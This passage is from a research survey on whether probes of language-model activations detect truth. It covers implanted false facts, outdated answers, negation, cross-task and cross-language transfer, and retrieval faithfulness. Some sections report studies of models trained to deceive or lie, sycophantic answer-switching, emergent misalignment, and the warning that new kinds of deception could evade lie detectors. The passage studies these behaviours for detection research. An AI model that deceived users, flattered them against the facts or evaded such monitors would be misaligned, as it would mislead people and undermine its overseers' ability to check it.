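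The controls may not remove every shortcut. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down one probe's direction. Some parts responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as we would hope, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or conventional. The probe may have exploited words for surprise, which were much more common in the synthetic documents than on ordinary web pages. If the documents presented false facts as more surprising than true ones, the true facts used as controls would not fully correct for this difference.

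A probe that separates an implanted claim from ordinary truths doesn't show that the model treats the claim as false. A person can remember reading a claim in a sensational magazine and still believe it. Likewise, a model's activations could mark a claim as unusual or recently learned while the model still uses it in its answers.

A failed probe also doesn't show that two internal states are the same. Slocum and colleagues looked for a single direction, in one layer of a fairly small model, that separated true claims from false ones across very different topics. A nonlinear probe, or one trained on more topics, might have caught some of the false claims they missed. Their results are best described as pairs of true and false claims that one kind of detector could not tell apart.

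### Words for falsity in the activations

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of disbelief without training a probe on true and false statements. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model into words by estimating how it would affect the model's final output. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

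Implanting facts one by one requires a new training run each time, so researchers wanted a single model that would accept any statement placed in a marked slot at the start of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed, and tested the model on facts it had not seen. For comparison, they trained 25 models on one false fact each.

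The table shows the average count in layers 16 to 28 right after the model reads the slot, before it begins to answer.

| Model | Statement in the slot | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the slot | False | 0.013 |
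| Trained to accept the slot | True | 0.010 |

The clearest evidence comes from the models trained on one false fact. The lens detected no more sign of falsity for their implanted claim than for a true claim in the original model, so by this measure the implanted claim had come to resemble a true one. The lens still detected plenty of falsity in these models for other false claims.

The result for the model trained to accept the slot is harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger also gave it simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. When these were in the system prompt but outside the slot, the original model's count was 1.74, and the retrained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Inside the slot, the retrained models' counts fell almost to zero. Training may therefore have taught the model to treat a statement in the slot as true, or it may only have suppressed the usual reaction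 to false statements there.

They also challenged the models twice about each false statement. The original model maintained the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained to accept the slot did so in 47%. Within that trained model, the falsity count did not predict which claims it would maintain (correlation 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for using the statement without citing the prompt, it was somewhat less likely to maintain claims with higher counts. The lens seems better at showing differences between models than how firmly a model holds a particular claim.

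### Outdated answers

Implanted facts are artificial, but what a model has learned can also become false when the world changes after training. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models to name people in various positions, including heads of government and football coaches. For example, Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him after the model's cutoff.

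A linear probe trained on labels from dated Wikidata records predicted whether a question's answer had changed since the model's cutoff, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods designed to detect errors or uncertainty averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance.

This may seem to conflict with the argument from duplicates, since a model can't contain news from after its training. But it can contain information about which facts are likely to change. Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with a formula that uses only the rate at which a position changed hands before the cutoff:

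$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau)},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of changes per year, $\tau$ is the cutoff and $t_q$ is the year in the question. If a football club changes its coach every two years on average, the estimated chance of a change within three years of the cutoff is $1 - e^{-1.5}$, or about 78%. For an office that changes hands every eight years, it is about 31%.

The formula had an AUROC of 0.709 and the probe 0.905 on questions about positions that had changed hands before the cutoff, so the probe used more than past rates of change. A model might have learned, for instance, that Wolf was in a final term and that an election was due. The probe also averaged 0.821 when tested on a kind of position left out of its training.

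Elbadry and colleagues give another reason to think the probes detect something specific to each model. They asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. But each model's probe was trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

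A probe like this is useful for deciding which answers to look up, because it estimates the risk that an answer is out of date. But if two coaches seemed equally secure in their jobs at the training cutoff and one unexpectedly resigned a month later, nothing in the model would show which one had resigned.

### Common misconceptions

Probing studies of misconceptions that models learned from ordinary text are harder to find. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) comes close. Its probes identified which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong multiple-choice option with 41% to 47% accuracy, more than four times the accuracy of always naming the most common misconception. But a model may represent a misconception because it recognises other people's mistakes, so this result doesn't show what happens when the model makes the mistake itself.

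Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied models' answers instead of their activations. They gave a model labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had it label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to recognise what sounds true would get both wrong.

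When tested at many points during training, the models switched back and forth between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, rather than improving steadily. Their performance on ordinary tests stayed stable over the same period. This suggests that a model can learn both a misconception and its correction, and that further training can change which one determines the answer. A probe might then find evidence of both.

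### Falsehoods a model has learned and falsehoods it makes up

Implanted facts are falsehoods the model has learned, not confabulations. If a probe can't separate them from truths, it fails to detect truth, but this doesn't show that it fails to detect confabulation. The same applies to a false statement that a model accepts from the prompt, because the statement is grounded in the prompt.

Made-up answers differ from outdated ones. Elbadry and colleagues compared the two directly, using only questions whose correct answer had changed since the cutoff. In one group, the model named someone who had held the position before the cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. In the other, it named someone who did not appear in the records, such as Slaven Bilić as coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva.

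A probe separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, averaging 0.96. Every answer in both groups was wrong, so the probe could not have succeeded by detecting truth. It must have detected some difference between answers with a basis in the records and answers without one, which is much closer to detecting grounding.

Wikidata may lack some past coaches, so an unmatched answer wasn't necessarily invented. The groups may also differ in how well known the clubs and offices are, and Cheang and colleagues found that popularity alone can identify many unassociated hallucinations. Still, the result agrees with their finding that errors with little basis in stored information are fairly easy to detect.

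These experiments suggest that falsehoods and truths a model has learned can produce similar internal states, and that falsehoods it makes up with little relevant knowledge usually produce different ones. Associated hallucinations, such as the Chicago error, fall between these cases.

A model can also state a falsehood because it is playing a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They measured truth-probe scores for claims that these people would have accepted but we now know to be false. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05.

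For comparison, they examined a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims in 56% of challenges, compared with 14% for the models trained to play historical figures. So a model's answers can change a great deal while the probe's scores hardly change. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend a false fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the falsehood.

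### How far implanted facts resemble natural errors

A language model can also learn falsehoods from ordinary text that nobody wrote to implant them. Whether the results for implanted facts apply to these falsehoods depends on how similar the two are.

One similarity is that models don't seem to need a trustworthy source to learn a claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document stating that it was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made training less effective at implanting egregious claims but had little effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the models could recognise that the documents were false, yet training on them still implanted the claims. An error in ordinary text carries no such warning, so it should be at least as easy to learn if the model encounters it often enough.

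That last condition matters because implanted facts receive unusually concentrated support. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, claims typically took hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A wrong birthplace that appears on three web pages may leave a much weaker trace, and a model's answer about it could be closer to a guess than a learned falsehood.

Concentrated training also leaves traces that ordinary learning may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on implanted facts shifts its activations towards the topic of those facts. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this shift, but also affected how far the model accepted the claim. In the experiment with 60 topics, Slocum and colleagues left out the ordinary web pages to save computation, which probably made such traces stronger.

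Sutradhar and Roger found a broader side effect when they asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models trained on a single false fact. The training hardly changed their answers about real things. Implanting a false fact can therefore weaken a model's ability to recognise that something is unfamiliar, and detectors rely partly on that ability to catch made-up answers.

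These marks should make implanted falsehoods easier to detect than natural ones. The claims that escaped detection despite them are therefore strong evidence that some learned falsehoods can pass for truths. It is still unclear whether a model has really accepted an implanted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that determining this is essentially the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes, and that role-play can complicate both.

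Another difference may make popular myths easier to detect than the false claims in the synthetic documents. The synthetic documents all agree with each other, but training data that contain a popular myth usually contain corrections of it too. A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains has probably also learned that people call it a myth, and this could show in its activations. Researchers could test this on models with public training data, such as OLMo 3, by counting the passages that assert each myth and the passages that correct it. If corrections affect the activations, a probe should do better on the 10% myth than on an obscure wrong date that every source has copied.

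## Whether probes read truth or a feature of their training data

Some of the probes that Slocum and colleagues trained to detect implanted falsehoods were partly detecting the synthetic documents. Any truth probe can fail this way, because any feature of the activations that correlates with the labels helps the probe fit its training examples, even if that feature has little to do with truth. Statisticians call such a feature a confound.

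A question's topic can be a confound. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 geography questions right but only 20 of 100 football questions. A probe that detects only the topic, and flags every football answer as wrong, has an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole set. On football questions alone its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score.

A probe can also pick up on length and phrasing, since made-up answers tend to be longer and a model may word them differently. It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting common belief. Nearly everything people write about which country a city is in is true, so on such sentences a probe that detects common belief would do as well as one that detects truth. But the common-belief probe would also classify as true the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

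A confound can be detected only by testing the probe on examples where relying on the confound would give the wrong answer. Researchers therefore train a probe on one kind of data and test whether it is still accurate on another.

### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth and changes little else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test two early methods on LLaMA 30b: Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search.

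They trained classifiers on Azaria and Mitchell's statements about several topics, then tested them on a new topic, scientific facts, using both the original statements (such as "The earth orbits the sun") and negated versions (such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). They then trained new classifiers on a larger set that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives the accuracies. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

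| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

A classifier that ignored the negation would have been right on fewer than 20% of the negated facts. So the negation affected the scores, but not enough to reverse most of them. Although the extra training had included the positive form of every one of these facts, the new classifiers were still only slightly better than guessing.

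Contrast-consistent search did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a sentence and its negation, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The probe for layer 56 had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and sentences with one an average of 0.01, although about half of each group were true. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average activation to prevent this, which should work for a linear probe. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probe was a small neural network, which can tell the two groups apart in other ways.

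Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better corrections and more varied training data might fix both failures, but they raise a problem that would remain. People can label only statements whose truth is clear, which excludes cases such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and commonly believed. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth would pass every test that uses the same sort of statement.

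Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but its requirement that probabilities be consistent doesn't single out truth either. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1.$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe could assign $x$ the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and assign the negation of $x$ one minus that probability. The two values would add up to one, as the probabilities that $x$ and its negation are true do.

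Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly may not show what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts don't express the uncle's views, even though they depend entirely on him. Levinstein and Herrmann follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in also requiring that the model use the pattern the probe finds, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting the facts.

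They leave open whether models have beliefs. Keeping track of truth may help a system predict the next word, so they reject the argument that a system trained only to predict can't do it. They think whether a given model does is largely a question for experiments.

### Signals that transfer between similar tasks

A detector in use would face much larger changes than negation. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, on tasks including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews.

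They first found that how well a probe works depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" makes the answer right or wrong. When they moved the probe from the end of the text to the answer itself, its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on Mistral-7B-Instruct's trivia answers and from 0.74 to 0.92 on the model's mathematics answers.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most did better than chance, but the measure was generous. It counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. For comparison, they also used a measure that requires no training, the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer. When they subtracted this measure's AUROC from the probe's, most of the apparent transfer disappeared. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks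 that need similar skills, such as among three sets of factual questions and among three sets of common-sense problems. They conclude that models have many signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

Much of what transferred may therefore have been ordinary uncertainty. Another of their experiments supports this. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of those answers from a single answer's activations. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for detecting questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

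The signal is narrow but shouldn't be dismissed for that, because within a task probes detect more than how often an answer comes up. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model had no preference for the right answer.

### One general direction or many narrow ones

When a probe fails to transfer, either no general signal exists or the probe missed it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built two tests of lying.

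The first test covers sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model answered a science question, then answered it again with a note in which a user with relevant expertise favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the new answer counted as a lie.

In the second test, each statement came after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Making a true statement goes against that instruction, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

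Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. On the pretence test, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for doing what the user asked should have scored near 1, but the actual scores were near 0.5.

A probe trained on the pretence test had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is worse than chance, in large part because the true statements in training counted as lies. If the probe had learned to detect only truth, this AUROC would have been close to 0.

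Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on each. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist, alongside narrower ones. When they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find other directions that worked for one kind of data and were near chance on the rest.

A general direction may not correspond to a single truth signal in the model. Suppose that truth about geography affects only the first of two numbers in an activation, and truth about fiction affects only the second. The direction (1, 1) would separate true from false in both subjects, although the model would have no common signal for them. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their steering experiment. On factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for the correct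 answer over a wrong one, while steering it along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. If the model doesn't use the general direction, that direction fails Harding's second requirement, even though a probe can use it to separate true from false.

They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. For two probes with directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test data with covariance $\Sigma$, they computed

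$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between their directions. This is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a probe trained on that data will do about as well. But the correlation does explain why two directions that look almost unrelated can work equally well, since they may differ only along dimensions where the data hardly vary.

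The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of data on which it succeeded, so its results don't show whether a detector in use would work on unfamiliar kinds. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could evade even a detector with very broad training.

### Layers, instructions and harder statements

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) kept the subject matter fixed and varied three other things, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

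Whether a probe works on negated sentences depends partly on the layer it reads. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified sentences of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs of about 0, so they ranked the false sentence above the true one in nearly every pair. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe handled both. Early probes apparently detect something like whether the city and country belong together, before the model has taken the negation into account. This may explain some failures on negated statements, but not those reported by Levinstein and Herrmann, who used late layers.

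The second was the instruction. In one condition the model just processed the statement, and in another it was first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles in some layers, and probes trained without the question did much worse when it was present. However, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question was included, and transferred poorly when it wasn't.

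The third was difficulty. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, but with five it has to keep count. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five had 0.82. Every statement required the same knowledge of where cities are, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length.

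These results suggest that truth directions are most reliable for facts the model can recall, and less reliable for claims it has to work out, such as a total or a count.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also fail because its training examples never separated truth from something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

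In conversations with an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the expected answer, so no amount of such data can show which one it has learned. In conversations with a rival, the two are always opposite, so if the probe detects the truth with an AUROC of $a$, it must detect the expected answer with an AUROC of $1 - a$.

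In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at identifying the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth in a form that a probe could read. In another model, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986, so their scores on familiar data did not predict which one would fail.

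The game is far simpler than real use. The secret is in the prompt, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same ambiguity explains other researchers' failures. But ordinary truth probes have a similar ambiguity, because a chatbot's training rewards answers that people expect, and on easy questions the expected answer is the true one.

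### From English to Arabic

If a probe detected truth, the language of the question should make little difference. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an Arabic translation of it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. The detector was a small neural network that used summaries of how the activations and attention changed from layer to layer, along with token probabilities. The AUROCs were:

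| Model | Trained and tested in English | Trained and tested in Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English worked as well on Arabic answers as one trained in Arabic. For SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, detectors trained in either language did worse than chance on the other. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models have more similar internal states in the two languages. That fits most of their results, but Aya is also multilingual, and the detector's score on its English answers fell from 0.83 to 0.57 when the detector was trained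 in Arabic.

The test set had only 193 questions, so small differences mean little. The detector also relied on summaries, which may discard information that a probe on the raw activations could use. Even so, a detector that scores well in English may be close to useless in another language, and testing it only in English would not reveal this.

### Four-class labels

Most of these studies look for confounds after training. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to design labels that make confounds useless. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then added the word "True" or "False" after the answer and recorded the activations at that word. The probe has to predict whether the added word agrees with the mark:

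| Answer to "What is the capital of Connecticut?" | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford (right) | True | Agrees |
| Hartford (right) | False | Disagrees |
| Boston (wrong) | True | Disagrees |
| Boston (wrong) | False | Agrees |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes, so nothing about the question and answer alone can predict the label, which is whether the added word agrees with the answer's mark. Suppose that 80 out of 100 long answers are wrong, and that "True" follows half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, while "False" follows the rest. "True" agrees with the mark for 10 answers and disagrees for 40, while "False" agrees for 40 and disagrees for 10. In total, the word agrees for 50 answers and disagrees for 50, so an answer's length doesn't help predict the label. Neither does its phrasing, its topic, or the added word by itself.

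Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA with these labels and tested them, without further training, on two other sets of questions. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, and from HaluEval they used only the questions, without the accompanying passages. For comparison, they trained similar networks in the usual way, to predict right or wrong at the end of the answer. The AUROCs were:

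| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Four-class | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four-class | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four-class | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as we would expect if those labels had let the probes exploit confounds in TriviaQA. Overall, the four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens and predict different things, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

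Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their design. It prevents a probe from predicting the label from the answer's length alone or the added word alone, but not from the two together. In the example above, a probe that predicted "agrees" for long answers followed by "False" would be right 80% of the time. A neural network can learn such a rule from separate signals for length and for the word, but a linear probe can't. The neural networks outperformed linear probes in most of the tests. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that correctness doesn't lie along a single direction, but the networks would also do better if they were combining the added word with a confound.

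The paper concludes that models do encode a general signal of correctness that transfers between datasets. All six results on new datasets were statistically significant, but with thousands of test examples even a small effect can be significant. An AUROC of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing, and even the best result, 0.74, means that an incorrect answer scores higher than a correct one in about a quarter of pairs. The signal also depended on the added word. Without it, the Gemma probe still scored 0.70 on TriviaQA, but the neural networks for Llama and Qwen did no better than chance.

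All three datasets also consist of short factual questions, which call on the same skill by Orgad and colleagues' standard. Transfer among them therefore doesn't count against the view that each skill has its own signal. It also doesn't show that the signal is truth. The probes may instead be detecting recall of stored facts, which would help on all three datasets and would be weakest on PopQA's obscure subjects, where all three four-class probes had their lowest scores. The experiment is good evidence that some signal transfers between sets of trivia questions, but it does little to identify that signal.

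### Whether models represent anything that could be true

In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Jakub Mácha says he thinks the design of current models leaves no representation of truth to find inside them. He argues roughly that a model must represent truth to produce only true claims. Propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can be true or false, but words cannot. Current models represent meaning at the level of tokens, so they represent nothing that could be true or false. Better training data would not help, in his view, because a model could still combine accurate information into a false sentence.

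Mácha requires a proposition to have a definite value, such as true, false or a probability. It must be possible to find and change the proposition separately from others. The model's training or design must also link it to a state of affairs that someone can verify, or to a good substitute such as a curated database.

The second requirement has the best evidence. Mácha cites an experiment in which correcting a model's claim about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Similarly, implanting one false fact in Sutradhar and Roger's models made them more likely to accept invented things as real. Models don't seem to store facts as separate entries that can be edited one at a time.

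The models' activations could still carry information about truth. When Marks and Tegmark altered the activations at the end of a statement, the model changed its verdict on the whole statement, which is hard to explain if it represents only separate words. The argument's first step is also doubtful, because a pocket calculator produces true sums without any internal state that marks them as true. Mácha's third requirement concerns a link to the world, so a probe that reads only activations could not confirm that a model meets it.

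Mácha proposes building future models with propositions as their basic units, while Chalmers hopes to find propositions in the middle layers of existing models. The transfer experiments give Chalmers's hope some support, because probes do find signals about whole statements. But those signals vary with the layer, the task and the instruction, which we would not expect if each proposition were clearly marked as true or false.

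### Does the signal grow with model size?

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Bhandari and colleagues tested models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Poulis and colleagues 2 to 9 billion, Orgad and colleagues 7 to 8 billion, and Alansari and colleagues up to 14 billion. Levinstein and Herrmann used a model with about 30 billion, and Ying and colleagues used models with 3 to 70 billion. Probes trained and tested on the same task have worked on models with up to 405 billion parameters, but none of these studies tested transfer in models above 70 billion.

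Marks and Tegmark's work suggests that linear probes separate true statements from false ones more easily as models grow. It is less certain whether the probes also transfer better. In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes trained on four types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 0.62 in the 70-billion one. The AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions, so training the models as assistants made much more difference than a roughly ninefold increase in size.

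*Did you lie* found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. Probes may therefore get better with larger models at detecting the kind of falsehood their developers anticipated, without becoming more reliable on other kinds.

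## Whether checking a claim against its source adds what internal states lack

Most of the detectors described so far classify a claim without comparing it with a source. Others make that comparison, and how much this helps depends on whether the source is a document in the prompt, the training data or the fact itself.

### A document in the prompt

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can then draw on both the passages and what it learned in training. Several detectors are designed to measure how much each contributes to an answer.

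Lookback Lens, a 2024 method, used only attention weights, comparing those on the supplied passages with those on the words already generated. Its successor, ReDeEP, separately scored the model's use of the passages and its use of stored knowledge. *InterpDetect* (2025) explains that attention brings in information from the passages, while the feed-forward networks in each layer add stored knowledge. According to ReDeEP, hallucinations often arise when the later layers add too much stored knowledge and attention takes too little from the passages.

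*FACTUM* (2026), a method for finding false citations, identifies weaknesses in both of ReDeEP's scores. The score for supplied text covers the whole prompt, including the system's instructions and the user's question, and the score for stored knowledge depends on an unreliable way of translating activations into words. *LUMINA* (2025) keeps ReDeEP's basic idea, scoring each token by how far the model relied on stored knowledge instead of the passages, then averaging the scores over the answer. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, trained an attention-based classifier that caught up to 77% of the answers inconsistent with the supplied text.

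*SIRIN* (2026) compares probes with models trained to judge the text alone. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers labelled for unsupported content, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for question answering, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for small text classifiers. On summaries, a probe scored 0.83 and the classifiers 0.62 to 0.63. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, a language model trained as a judge beat the best probe, 0.87 to 0.78. The RAGTruth scores are approximate because RAGTruth's labels miss many unsupported phrases, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), so a detector loses points when it correctly flags one of them.

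The RAGTruth probes read the activations of a separate model, Qwen3-4B, as it processed the finished text, because the activations of the models that wrote the answers were unavailable. The probes could therefore detect whether the passage supports the answer, but not whether the model that wrote the answer used the passage. For example, if a passage states that Obama was born in Honolulu, a model might ignore it and recall the city from training. Its answer would agree with the passage without being grounded in it. Detecting this requires examining the model that wrote the answer, as ReDeEP does, or rerunning that model without the passage.

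Neither kind of detector checks whether the passage is true. In the earlier example, the passage dates Google's founding to 2001. A faithfulness detector should pass the answer "2001" and flag "1998", the correct year. Models often follow misleading passages. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without a document, but only 42.0% when given a misleading one. Telling models to be sceptical of the text was not enough to prevent such errors.

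Some measures of faithfulness don't require a document. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one based on whether claims contradict the supplied text. Answers written with retrieved passages scored about 0.90, and answers written without passages scored 0.978 because they had no text to contradict.

### Searching the training data

A few developers publish their models' training data, so anyone can search it for a claim's source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this in real time for the OLMo models. It highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens of training data, and shows the documents that contain them.

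In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) found that matching words in the training data are only weak evidence that a RedPajama model's answer is right. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of training data and counted how often short sequences from each question and answer appeared there. The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better than any of these counts. For trivia questions without a supplied passage, the counts for the question had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because they were stock phrases.

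Combining the counts with log-probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of a small decision tree rose from 77% to 78%. On NQ-Open, it rose from 59% to 73%, but the results there varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on the answer's log-probability already reached 64%. The combined version also used the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain.

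Counting words doesn't show whether a document states a claim or only mentions its parts. Many documents contain both "Obama" and "Chicago" without supporting the claim that he was born there. "Portland" is also common, whether or not any document mentions Brenda Johnston.

Influence functions address the causal side of the question. Applying Bernecker's test for remembering to a model would mean removing a text from the training data, retraining, and seeing whether the answer changes. Doing this for every text would take far too much computation, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

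$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

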